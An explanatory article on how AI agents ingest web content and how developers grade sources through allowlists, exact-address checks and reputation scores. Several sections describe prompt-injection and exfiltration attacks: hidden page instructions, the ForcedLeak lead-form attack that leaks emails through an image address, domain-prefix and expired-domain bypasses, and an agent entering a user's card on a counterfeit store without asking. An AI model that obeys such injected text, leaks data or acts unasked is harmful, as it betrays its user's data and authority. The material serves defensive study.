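# Source reputation and provenance as trust levels for web content read by AI agents

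## What an agent takes in when it reads the web

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a user's goal by calling tools, such as a search engine, a page fetcher or a browser. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives much the same working description and notes that the term has no settled definition. Such agents read pages, forum posts, documents and search results written by people whom neither the user nor the developer knows. Developers try to grade this material by where it comes from. A trust level is a grade that a developer attaches to a source or a piece of content, and it determines what the agent may do with that material. The possible grounds for the grade depend on what reaches the model, which differs from what a person sees in a browser.

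### From a query to an answer

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book a quiet double room in Lisbon for three nights in March, at less than 150 euros a night. The agent has the user's name, the dates and a saved payment card.

The model writes a query, perhaps "quiet hotel Lisbon old town", and the code around the model, called the harness, sends it to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each result as an object with four fields: the address, the title, a snippet and, where available, text extracted from the page. Commercial tools return slightly different fields. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *Web search tool*, lists an address, a title, the date of the site's last update and the encrypted content, which Anthropic's servers decrypt for the model. Neither list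 has a field for the author, so the address is the main evidence of where the text came from.

A snippet is the short summary that a search engine shows or returns with each result. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, Google builds snippets mostly from the page's own content and favours the passage that best fits the query, so one page can yield different snippets for different searches. A search for a quiet hotel may therefore bring up a sentence from a guest's review. Google also sometimes uses the meta description, a summary that the site puts in the page's code, where visitors don't see it. Sometimes an agent can read only the snippet. About 30% of the ordinary results that Chen and colleagues collected for their experiments offered nothing longer, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading.

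The harness then puts the results into the model's context, the text the model works from at each step. The context also contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. With the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result goes in, relevant or not. In newer versions, Claude can write code that filters the results first. Anthropic presents this filtering, which doesn't check sources, as a way to drop irrelevant text and reduce processing.

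Next the model picks a promising address and opens it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a service that retrieves the full text of a web page or PDF. An average web page comes to about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments that models process. As of June 2026, the tool did not support pages generated by JavaScript, code that many sites use to load prices or reviews after the page opens. It may return a stored copy instead of the current page, and it cuts off content beyond a limit the developer can set. OpenAI's web search tool for developers is similar and can search, open a page, and look for something within a page.

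The model can repeat this loop many times before it writes an answer with citations. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites. A user who checks every citation may still miss some of the text that shaped the answer.

### What the conversion throws away

To book the room, the agent has to type into forms and press buttons, so it needs a browser and some way to perceive the page. It may read text from the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. It may read the accessibility tree, a slimmer version that browsers maintain for screen readers. Or it may look at a screenshot. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows a Wikipedia home page in all these forms. In the accessibility tree, the page shrinks to numbered lines, each with a role such as "heading" or "link", a label, and a note on whether the element is visible or clickable. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives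 the example of one form field that takes over 100 lines of page code but only a few lines of accessibility tree. The shorter version leaves out some detail. *Read More, Think More* (2026) describes the accessibility tree as focused on interactive elements, while the page's code keeps more of the document's structure.

None of these views matches what a person sees. An agent that reads structured text may consider a button far below the visible part of the page, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out, while an agent that works from screenshots must scroll to find it. Text that a page's code hides from visitors can also reach the agent. An agent can miss parts of a page too. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) notes that a hidden form field is missing from the accessibility tree even though the browser submits it with the rest of the form, so an agent can send something it never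 saw.

For trust levels, the most serious loss is the record of where each piece of content came from. That source can be identified by domain or by origin. A domain is the registered name in a web address, such as example.org, together with its subdomains, such as shop.example.org. Browsers separate sites by origin, a finer unit that combines the scheme (http or https), the host (the server's full name) and the port (a number that identifies one service on that server). So www.example.org and shop.example.org share a domain but are two origins. Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin cannot read or act on content from another. An advertisement often sits in a frame, a window within the page that shows a document from somewhere else, and the policy keeps the advertisement's code away from the payment form next to it.

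Iqbal argues that converting the page to text or an image undoes this protection. The model receives the advertisement and the payment form together, with no reliable sign that they came from different parties. The advertisement's code still cannot touch the form, but its text could lead the agent to act on the form with the user's authority. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into using powers the outsider lacks. Websites also strip anything a browser could run as code from the text that visitors post, but instructions in plain English contain no code and get through. Finally, browsers rely on the user to notice the site's origin in the address bar and to approve access to the camera, and these checks offer little protection when no one is looking at the page.

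Iqbal makes this case in support of a new defence, and so may overstate it. But the loss of origin information is easy to confirm, because the accessibility tree lines in *TimeWarp* include roles and labels but no origins. Web pages also routinely mix content from different parties. Iqbal cites a measurement that found third parties on 92% of pages, and a median of 66 third parties per site among the top thousand sites.

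### Strangers' text and its authority

A counterparty is anyone or anything the agent deals with other than its user and the business that runs it. When an agent reads the web, the counterparty is whoever put up an anonymous page, answered a question on a forum, uploaded a document or got a site into the search results. Unlike a colleague who sends a file or a supplier with an account, these people have no relationship with the user. They have signed no contract and usually do not know that the user exists, and the user could seldom find them if something went wrong. This can change during a task. For example, a hotel becomes a contracting party once the agent has booked a room there.

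Web content has no authority to instruct the agent, even when it comes from a government ministry. If the ministry's page lists two photographs as a requirement for a visa application, the agent may find two photographs, but it does so because the user wants the visa and the page supplied a relevant fact. A trust level can determine whether the agent opens a page and how much weight it gives the content, but it cannot give the page's author authority over the agent. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have built a ranking of authority into their models, called an instruction hierarchy, which defines how the model should behave when third-party text conflicts with the developer's instructions.

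Models do not always follow the ranking, because instructions and information both reach them as text in the same context. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content that an agent will read, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. (In direct injection, the user types the manipulative text.) The text does not have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers wrote as a routine office email about a restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI concludes that detecting such a message becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

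According to OpenAI, attackers most often want ChatGPT to send private data from a conversation to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration. An agent can leak data just by opening a web address, because the address can carry data after a question mark and whoever runs the server receives it. Anthropic therefore lets its fetch tool open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or a search result, and not addresses that the model has composed, though it still warns of a residual risk. Iqbal cites reports that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led deployed agents to leak one-time login codes and credit card numbers.

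### Three questions inside "is this source trusted?"

People who ask whether an agent should trust a source may be asking whether its content is true, whether the content is safe to read, or whether the source is safe to send data to. These questions often have different answers for the same source.

A web page can be accurate and still be unsafe for an agent to read. For example, someone could copy the Lisbon tram timetable correctly onto a page and add an instruction for agents in text that human visitors can't see. Fact-checking the visible page would not reveal the problem, because everything on it is true.

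Content is safe to read if it cannot get the agent to do something the user did not ask for. A fake hotel review written with no thought of AI agents is safe in this sense, but it is still false. Chen and colleagues measured something close to this difference by hiding the same recommendation in the same invisible parts of a page, either as a command to the agent or as a plain statement of supposed fact. Across 44 queries, Google's Gemini-3-Flash recommended the attacker's product 2.3% of the time with the command and 18.2% with the false statement. Most of the other twelve models resisted both versions, and the averages were 0.3% and 2.4%. The contrast therefore rests largely on one model, but it shows that an agent can reject a recommendation given as a command and still accept it when it is stated as fact.

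Whether it is safe to send data to a source depends on the data and the task. It is appropriate to give a large booking site the card number that pays for the room, even though its pages are full of reviews that may be false or written to manipulate. An encyclopedia article can be accurate and harmless to read, but its publisher has no reason to receive the user's passport number. Fake shops are especially unsafe to send data to. Iqbal reports a test in which researchers sent Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, to a counterfeit Walmart store to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, it entered the user's stored address and card number and placed the order within seconds, without checking with the user. A counterfeit store can collect this data through an ordinary checkout form, without hidden instructions, if the agent mistakes it for the real store.

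### One hotel page, four authors

In the Lisbon example, the agent has followed a search result to a hotel's page on a well-known booking site. Four parties wrote the content on that page.

| Part of the page | Who wrote it | Where the browser gets it | Use to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules, search filters, payment form | The booking site | The site's own origin | Terms, and the booking itself |
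| Description of the rooms | The property owner | The site's own origin | Size, beds, location |
| Guest reviews | Guests, or people posing as guests | The site's own origin | Whether the room is quiet |
| Advertisement in a frame | An advertiser | Another origin | None |

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) labelled pages from Booking.com and two other sites by hand. They count content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it, whatever its origin. By that definition, only the top row of the table is trusted, and they assume that the site's owner is honest. Checking the origin distinguishes only the advertisement, because the site serves the property owner's description and the guests' reviews from the same origin as its own payment form. A list of permitted domains is coarser still, because it allows or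 blocks the whole page.

The agent cannot simply skip reviews by strangers, either. The user asked for a quiet room, and past guests are the people most likely to know whether it is quiet. The booking site probably has no first-hand knowledge, and the owner has a reason to play down noise from a bar below. But the agent knows less about the guests than about the site or the owner, and it reads their reviews while it holds the user's card and can submit forms to other parties. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. One proposed safeguard is to forbid any agent to have all three at once. That would rule out an agent that reads reviews and then pays for the room with the same card in reach throughout.

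## Domain allowlists and checks on the exact address

An agent that can open any address can read any stranger's text and send data to any stranger's server. Developers can reduce both risks by limiting which addresses it opens. An allowlist lists the only domains an agent may visit, and a blocklist lists domains it may not visit. The difference matters most for sites that nobody has assessed, which an agent can visit under a blocklist but not under an allowlist. New domains cost little, so an attacker can move to one that no blocklist contains yet. An allowlist avoids that problem but shuts out most of the web.

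Both lists consist of names, which are only indirect evidence of who runs a site. A developer who adds a booking site to an allowlist means to trust a particular company, but the code that enforces the list can only compare text. The list therefore works only if the code compares the right part of the address and the company still controls everything the name covers.

### How the matching works

The harness should make the comparison in ordinary code before it opens an address, because text on a web page can mislead a model but not a fixed rule. The code first extracts the host. In `https://shop.example.org/rooms?nights=3`, the host is `shop.example.org`, and everything after it is a path and a query for that server to interpret. The end of the host name determines who controls it. Whoever registered `example.org` controls every name that ends in `.example.org`, but the owner of `attacker.example`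 can put anything in front of their own domain, including `example.org`, to make `example.org.attacker.example`.

Code that checks only the start of an address can mistake an untrusted host for a trusted one. Vulners' *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* lists such a flaw in Anthropic's programming agent, which tested whether an address started with a trusted name such as `docs.python.org`. The host `docs.python.org.attacker.example` also starts with that name but belongs to someone else, so the agent could have contacted it without asking.

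Two domain names can also look identical but contain different characters. Anthropic has warned developers that the first letter of "amazon.com" may be a Cyrillic character. An allowlist rejects the imitation unless somebody has pasted it into the list by mistake, but a blocklist lets it through because it doesn't match the entry for the real name.

Next, the code compares the host with each entry, and the same entry can mean different things in different tools. In the search filters described in Anthropic's *Server tools* and OpenAI's *Web search*, `example.com` also covers subdomains such as `docs.example.com`. In mercurialsolo's *URL allowlist*, part of a small open-source tool, `example.com` matches only itself. Including subdomains there requires `*.example.com`, where the asterisk stands for any name. Anthropic's search filter rejects that wildcard as an error. Anthropic's separate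 list of links that open without a confirmation prompt ignores a bare `example.com` because each web entry must begin with "https". A developer who copies a list from one tool to another may allow more than intended, or nothing.

Some tools let an entry include a path, so that it covers only part of a site. With Anthropic's search tool, `example.com/blog` covers everything under that path. The fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches a page. Such an entry blocks nothing on a blocklist, and on an allowlist it keeps the agent out of pages the developer wanted it to read. Anthropic's earlier documentation told developers that the fetch tool supported paths, so anyone who wrote a blocklist on that basis should check it.

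When an address matches both an allowed and a blocked entry, the code needs a rule for which one applies. Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, a guide for companies whose staff use an agent in the Edge browser, gives two rules. Blocked sites take precedence over allowed ones, and more specific subdomains take precedence over less specific ones. If an administrator allows a domain and blocks one of its subdomains, both rules block the subdomain. The rules conflict if the administrator blocks `example.org` and allows `docs.example.org`. Microsoft also writes that the blocklist "will always take precedence", which suggests that `docs.example.org` would stay blocked, but an administrator would do well to test this.

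Anthropic returns an error when a request contains both an allowlist and a blocklist. OpenAI documents a limit of 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains, but its sample code sets both lists. The sample allows five medical sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. If the allowlist works, the blocklist has no effect, because the agent could not reach those three sites anyway.

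Finally, the harness has to repeat the whole comparison before it follows a redirect, which is a server's reply that sends the visitor to another address.

Suppose the developer of the Lisbon hotel agent writes a list with three entries. It allows `example.org`, a booking site, and `*.example.net`, the subdomains of a transport company. It blocks `forum.example.net`, the company's public forum. A name without a wildcard matches only itself, a block overrides an allowance, and the code checks every redirect. All five addresses below use https.

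| Address | What the code finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `example.org/lisbon/rooms` | The host matches an entry exactly | Opens |
| `shop.example.org/lisbon` | The bare entry does not cover subdomains | Refused |
| `forum.example.net/thread/12` | The wildcard allows it, but the blocklist contains it | Refused |
| `example.org.attacker.example/rooms` | The host belongs to the owner of `attacker.example` | Refused |
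| `tickets.example.net/go?to=attacker.example` | The wildcard allows it, then the server redirects to an unlisted host | First request goes out, redirect refused |

Small changes to the rules would produce different results. Under Anthropic's or OpenAI's rule for subdomains, the agent would open the shop page. If the code compared only the start of the address, the agent would open the page on the attacker's host. If the harness checked only the first address and followed redirects automatically, the ticket link would also take the agent to the attacker.

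### Lists in current products

In October 2025, Microsoft released a preview of an agent, then called Actions in Edge, that operates the browser. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes two settings. In Balanced Mode, the default, the agent could work on a curated list of sites, and the user could approve others. Strict Mode overrode the curated list, so the user had to approve every site. Microsoft also kept a global blocklist of sites that were unsafe for the agent to read, and could update it within hours. SmartScreen, its security reputation service, separately blocked sites that Microsoft had confirmed as scams, phishing or malware.

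The agent could visit the curated sites, but Microsoft still marked data from every site as untrusted, checked it for malicious instructions, and kept the agent away from saved passwords and other form data. A second model checked whether the agent had drifted from its task. In Microsoft's example, the agent pauses to ask whether Wikipedia is relevant to the user's request.

By 2026, Microsoft had renamed the feature and added a looser setting. In Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the Light setting lets the agent work on most sites without asking, and Microsoft labels it the least secure. Balanced, which Microsoft recommends, lets the agent work on popular and commonly trusted sites but makes it ask about unfamiliar ones. Strict makes it ask before working on any site. At each prompt, the user can choose to always allow the site, allow it for a single action, or cancel. Users can also write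 their own allowlist and blocklist.

Approving a site gives the agent more than permission to read it, because the agent can use the browser's cookies and so is signed in to any approved site where the user is signed in. Someone who approves a webmail site to get one message summarised also gives the agent access to the mailbox, although Microsoft says the agent will ask for supervision on riskier sites such as email and banking.

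For companies, Microsoft lets the agent browse only domains that an administrator has authorised, and the feature does not run if the list is empty. The administrator can add single sites or switch on Microsoft's curated list of sites commonly used for work. A change can take up to 90 minutes to reach employees' computers, so the agent may still have access to a site after the administrator blocks it.

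Filters in developer tools work differently, because the developer sets them in advance and the software that runs the tool enforces them. A search filter limits which results reach the model, and a fetch filter limits which pages it can open, so one list does not necessarily control both. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes a version of Claude's desktop application for companies that get the model through another provider. In that version, the provider runs the searches, while a network allowlist on the local side controls fetching. A company could therefore block every request to a forum and still have text from that forum reach the model in a search snippet.

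OpenAI's web search tool had no domain filter at first, as someone who wanted to limit results to two shops learned in *Restricting Responses API Web Search to Specific Domains*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The current version has one, but the older preview version still does not. OpenAI also lets developers switch off live access, so that the agent works only from stored or indexed pages and does not contact outside sites during the search. The stored text may still be false or contain instructions.

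Developers should test whether a filter works as documented. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, another post on the forum, a developer reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, about 6%. Nobody seems to have confirmed the figure independently. The developer also notes that OpenAI's Python library left the blocklist out of its definitions, and a comment in OpenAI's sample code mentions the same omission in another published library. The omission doesn't explain the 13 cases, but it suggests that the blocklist received less attention than the allowlist.

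### When the list itself is wrong

In all the failures so far, the code misread an address or skipped a check. An allowlist can also fail when the code applies every rule correctly.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, gives redirects as one reason not to rely on lists of well-known sites. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, for example to count clicks. An attacker who finds such a link on a listed site can use it to send the agent to their own server. Checking every redirect solves this, but only if the harness controls each request. A developer who hands an address to a library or another company's service may not see the redirects.

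Wildcards cause a different problem when a company rents out names under its own domain. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes this problem for programming agents, which often run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own list of permitted destinations. A developer who wants the agent to reach one folder of files in Amazon's cloud might allow `*.amazonaws.com`. But any Amazon customer can get a host under that name, so the wildcard also matches hosts that attackers set up. Microsoft's cloud has the same problem. PromptArmor, a security vendor, advises developers to list only the exact host they need.

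Checking the exact host doesn't always help, because some large sites accept material from anyone. According to PromptArmor, an attacker could set up a form on an allowlisted document service and get an agent to submit private data to it. The agent would send the data to a reputable domain, but the attacker would receive it.

Finally, a domain name can change owners. In September 2025, the security company Noma published an attack called ForcedLeak on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Companies use Salesforce to keep records of customers and leads (potential customers). Visitors to a company's website can create a lead by filling in a form, and an attacker could put instructions for the agent in that form. When an employee later asked the agent about the lead, the agent read the instructions, looked up other leads' email addresses, and ended its answer with an image whose web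 address contained those email addresses. The employee's browser would send them to the attacker's server when it loaded the image.

Salesforce had a defence against this. As the developer Willison (2025) explains, its site used a content security policy, a set of rules that tells the browser which hosts it may load images from. One entry was a wildcard over a domain whose registration had expired. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* reports that the researchers bought the domain for $5. The browser then applied the policy correctly and accepted their server as a permitted source of images, because the domain was still on the list even though its owner had changed.

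ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* records that Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025 and that Salesforce deployed its fix on 8 September. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that Salesforce took back the domain and began to check the agent's output against a list of trusted addresses. This remedy for a neglected allowlist is itself an allowlist, so its value depends on upkeep. Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, says the new controls are partly meant to ensure that Salesforce maintains its trusted domains.

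The list in ForcedLeak controlled only where data could go. A list of websites the agent was permitted to read would not have kept the attacker's text out, because the text was already in the company's own customer records. ForcedLeak is therefore weak evidence about lists that control reading, but it shows why a developer needs a separate check on outgoing requests, even for an agent that reads only internal documents.

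Such a check matters more because these leaks are hard to notice. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed links in an entirely local set-up. Malicious pages caused an unintended outgoing request in about 89% of cases while the agent's reply to the user looked normal. In 95% of the successful attacks, checks that examined only the reply missed the leak. These rates are weak evidence of how often a commercial product would fail, but any agent that can open addresses on its own could leak data in the same way.

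### Checking the exact address

OpenAI's approach, published in January 2026, checks whether an exact address is safe to open and does not consider the site's reputation. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public pages and records their addresses, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If the crawler has seen it, the agent opens it. Otherwise, the system either has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning and lets the user decide.

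An address already in the crawler's records almost certainly doesn't contain the user's secrets. To leak them, the agent would have to compose an address containing the user's data during the conversation, and a crawler with no access to the conversation is very unlikely to have found that address already. This holds even if the attacker owns the site. The check also makes redirects less dangerous, because a public address that forwards the agent elsewhere has no private data in it to pass on.

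OpenAI says the check guarantees only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address itself when it fetches something. It states that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy, stop a site from manipulating the user, keep misleading or harmful instructions off a page, or make browsing safe in general. A page full of false claims passes once the crawler has recorded its address. Of the three questions from the previous section, the check addresses part of whether it is safe to send data to a source, but not whether the content is true or safe to read.

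That guarantee has a limit, which OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, explains that the agent's choice between several public addresses can reveal something even though no single address contains the secret. If an attacker has many pages in the crawler's records and gets the agent to pick one based on the secret, the attacker can see in the server's log which page it picked.

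Each visit to one of N addresses leaks at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 1,024 addresses, that is up to 10 bits per visit. A long email contains thousands of bits and would take hundreds of visits or more, which a monitoring system could notice. A six-digit login code contains only about 20 bits, so the check protects documents far better than short codes. The researcher suggests that the system could refuse to open the same address twice in one session, or keep a stored copy for a few minutes, so that an attacker could not reuse a small set of pages. He also warns that a check helps only where developers have installed it, and reports that ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps at one time lacked OpenAI's earlier protection.

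Anthropic's rule for its fetch tool also looks at the exact address. OpenAI checks whether the address was public independently of the conversation, while Anthropic checks whether it has already reached the model from outside, including through links on pages the agent has fetched. A weakness, Willison points out, is that many applications paste strangers' emails or documents into the user's message, and Anthropic's tool then accepts the addresses in that text as if the user had supplied them. The tool also accepts addresses in the results of the developer's own tools, though a newer setting lets developers exclude addresses that appear only there, which deals with part of the criticism. OpenAI's check has a similar exception. As Embrace The Red understands it, an address that the user enters directly counts as safe for the rest of the session.

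Anthropic's rule needs no index of the web, so it works on pages that no crawler has visited. But when the agent reads an attacker's page, the links on that page become eligible to be fetched at once, even if no crawler has seen them. Neither company presents its rule as sufficient. Anthropic tells developers who worry about leaks to consider adding an allowlist, limiting the number of fetches or disabling the tool.

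### What strict rules cost

How much an allowlist limits an agent depends on the task. An agent that files expense claims may need three company systems, which an administrator can list in a minute with almost no loss. The Lisbon agent is harder to confine because the best quiet room may be in a small guesthouse that takes bookings only on its own website, which a curated list of popular sites is unlikely to include. The developer could not list every guesthouse in the city either, since OpenAI's search filter stops at 100 domains and Anthropic warns that a long list can make a search request fail. A strict list would leave this agent with the big booking sites, whose pages contain a lot of text written by strangers.

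Consumer products soften the rule by asking the user, which takes up the user's attention. The user often knows no more about the guesthouse than the agent does and has to decide from a domain name. OpenAI argues that strict lists cause frequent warnings and false alarms, which train people to click through without thinking. It offers no measurements and is defending its own design, but the argument is plausible, because someone who has approved twenty harmless sites in a row has mostly learned that approval lets the task continue.

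In Edge, Microsoft calls "Allow once" the safest way to approve a site, but it also produces the most prompts. "Always allow" produces fewer, but the permission remains long after the user has stopped thinking about it. If an approved business closes and someone else buys its domain, the domain stays on the user's personal list, which is the same defect as in Salesforce's allowlist. An expiry date on each permission would limit that risk, but the browser would have to ask again from time to time.

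Checks on the exact address also produce false alarms. When the Lisbon agent searches for a room, the booking site may put the dates and number of guests into the address, and OpenAI's crawler will probably never have seen that combination. The address does contain the user's data, but the user wants the site to have it. OpenAI shows the user the address and warns that it may share information from the conversation, which gives the user some basis for a decision. A user can recognise travel dates in a booking address, but not a password that an attacker has told the agent to encode as random-looking letters.

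## Reputation scores for websites

A reputation score is a number or grade for a whole site, computed from ratings, links, traffic or its security record. It can give a user, or an agent deciding alone, evidence about an unfamiliar site beyond its domain name. Software can score millions of sites, far more than anyone could put on an allowlist. However, people use "reputation" for several different properties, and a site can do well on one and badly on another.

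### Popular, reliable, safe or highly ranked

Popularity is how many people visit a site or link to it. Editorial reliability depends on whether the publisher gets its facts right and corrects its errors. A security record lists what security companies have caught a site doing, such as spreading malware or phishing (imitating another site to collect passwords and card numbers). Search rank is a page's position in the results for one query, so a page can be first for one search and fortieth for another.

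Gossip sites show how much popularity and reliability can differ. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google looked at 15 of them. Fourteen were among the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's original measure of importance, which counts links and gives more weight to those from important pages. All 15 were in the bottom half for factual accuracy. Reliable sites can also have a low PageRank. The researchers checked 100 sites with very high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

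A gossip site that publishes false stories can have a clean security record, because false stories are not malware. A phishing page that copies its text from the bank it imitates is a security threat, even though most of what it states is true.

Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's SmartScreen service, warns in the text/plain post *AI Injection Attacks* against treating popular websites as trustworthy. People often ask him whether an agent could stay on "known good" sites, and he answers that SmartScreen has no list of trustworthy sites. The nearest thing is a "Top traffic" list of busy sites that are unlikely to be sources of phishing, malware or technical-support scams. A site on that list can still publish nonsense, and many of the busiest sites show comments, posts and advertisements by strangers.

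Lawrence also thinks blocking known bad sites is right but far from sufficient, because he doubts that a service like his would recognise a site that carries out prompt injection. A security record is therefore most useful for judging whether a site is safe to send data to, and editorial reliability is useful for judging whether its content is true. None of the four properties measures whether a page is safe for an agent to read.

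### Ratings by people and security services

NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check publish human reviewers' ratings of news outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check gives each outlet a credibility grade (low, medium or high), one of five grades for factual reporting and a label for political bias. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites a comparison that found a correlation of 0.81 between the two services' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is reassuring, although reviewers who share a background can also miss the same problems.

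Human reviewers can score only a small part of the web. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection that merges scores from six expert sources, and describes it as among the largest of its kind. The collection covers 11,520 domains, while one month of the paper's web data contains about 50 million, so the experts have scored roughly one domain in 4,400. They also concentrate on news, so their scores don't help the Lisbon agent assess a guesthouse or even a large booking site.

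Security services cover more sites but assess only whether a site is dangerous. SmartScreen and Google's Safe Browsing keep lists of sites they have identified as dangerous, and the browser checks addresses against them. Some commercial services also grade addresses by patterns in email and web traffic. A site missing from a list of dangerous sites may be harmless, or the service may not have found it yet.

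### TrustRank and links from approved sites

One way to cover more sites is to have people check a few and let software spread their judgement along links. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed this against web spam, which they define as pages made to mislead search engines. They assume that good pages seldom link to bad ones. An expert approves a small set of good sites, called seeds, and each seed passes some of its trust to the sites it links to, which pass some of it on in turn. The formula is

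t = α · T · t + (1 − α) · d

Here t is the list of trust scores, and T is a table that divides each site's score equally among the sites it links to. The list d gives the seeds equal shares that add up to 1 and every other site 0. The number α, usually 0.85, is the weight given to scores from links, and d gets the remaining weight. PageRank uses the same formula, but its d gives every site an equal share, including spammers' sites.

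The paper illustrates its notation with a graph of four pages and four links. Suppose the four pages are Lisbon sites and the expert has approved only the tourist office's site.

| Site | Links to | Start | After one round | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New guesthouse | Tourist office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tourist office (seed) | Hotel association | 1 | 0.15 | 0.235 |
| Hotel association | Tourist office, old hotel | 0 | 0.85 | 0.200 |
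| Old hotel | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.085 |

In the first round, the tourist office passes its whole score to the hotel association, because it has only one link. The association gets 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. No trusted site links to the tourist office yet, so it keeps only its share as a seed, 0.15 × 1 = 0.15. In the second round, the association divides its 0.85 between two links, and the tourist office and the old hotel each get 0.85 × 0.425, or about 0.36. After 20 rounds the scores have settled, and trust falls with distance from the seed. The guesthouse stays at zero because no site links to it, and its own link to the tourist office only passes trust forward.

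Gyöngyi and colleagues ran TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They examined 1,250 candidates by hand and kept 178 as seeds, all controlled by an identifiable institution or company, because such sites are less likely to deteriorate. They then sorted all the sites by score into 20 groups and checked a sample. The top five groups by TrustRank contained almost no spam. When they sorted by PageRank, nearly 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest group was spam. Gyöngyi judged the sample himself, which they acknowledged as a possible source of bias, but the difference is large.

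The paper describes two ways spammers can still obtain trust by getting a good site to link to them. They can post links on an unmoderated message board, or set up a useful resource, such as a copy of software documentation, and hide links to spam in it. A high TrustRank means only that a site is unlikely to be spam, so an honest site full of mistakes can score well if respected sites link to it.

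### Scoring a site by its facts

Dong and colleagues ignored links and tried to measure accuracy directly. They define a site's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for some fact is correct. Programs first extract facts from its pages in three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Nobody has checked most of these facts, so the method estimates the truth of the facts and the accuracy of the sites together:

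1. Assume that every site is right 80% of the time.
2. For each fact, calculate how probable each answer is, given which sites support it.
3. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new accuracies until the numbers settle.

Suppose three sites give the closing time of a Lisbon museum, and there are eleven possible answers. Two sites give 18:00 and one gives 19:00. If each site is 80% accurate, it gives the right answer with probability 0.8 and each of the ten wrong answers with probability 0.02. If 18:00 is right, the chance of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.0128. If 19:00 is right, it is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.00032, and the other nine answers are less likely still. The method therefore gives 18:00 a probability of about 97% and 19:00 about 2%. It adds the 97% to the averages of the two sites that agree and the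 2% to the third site's average.

This calculation treats the sites as independent. If one of the two had copied its answer from the other, each answer would have only one independent site behind it, and the probability of 18:00 would fall to about 45%. Dong and colleagues list copying among the problems they had not solved at web scale. An attacker who runs several sites could exploit this weakness by publishing the same answer on all of them.

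The programs that extract the facts also make mistakes, and more of them than the websites do. The method therefore also estimates whether the page really contains the answer that a program extracted from it. The researchers processed 2.8 billion extracted facts this way and scored 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in their data. Most of the rest provided too few facts. A website can also get a high score for trivial facts. For example, a site about Hindi films earned credit for repeatedly stating that the films were in Hindi.

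### How well software predicts the experts' ratings

Kondrup and colleagues tested how well software can predict a site's credibility from its text and links. They built monthly maps of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, and analysed those for October to December 2024. Each map contains page text and at least 45 million domains with a billion links between them. The software had to predict the merged expert score, which runs from 0 to 1, and separately classify domains as reliable or unreliable. For the second task, 662,575 domains had reference labels.

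For text, the researchers used language models to turn each site's pages into a list of numbers that represents their content, and trained a small network to predict credibility from it. For links, they trained a network that learns from sites up to three links away. They also combined the two. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, only the domain name and asked for a rating, with and without web search. The table gives the best result of each type for December.

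| Method | Average error in expert score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every site | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, domain name only | 0.162 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 | 54.4% |
| Links | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 83.6% |
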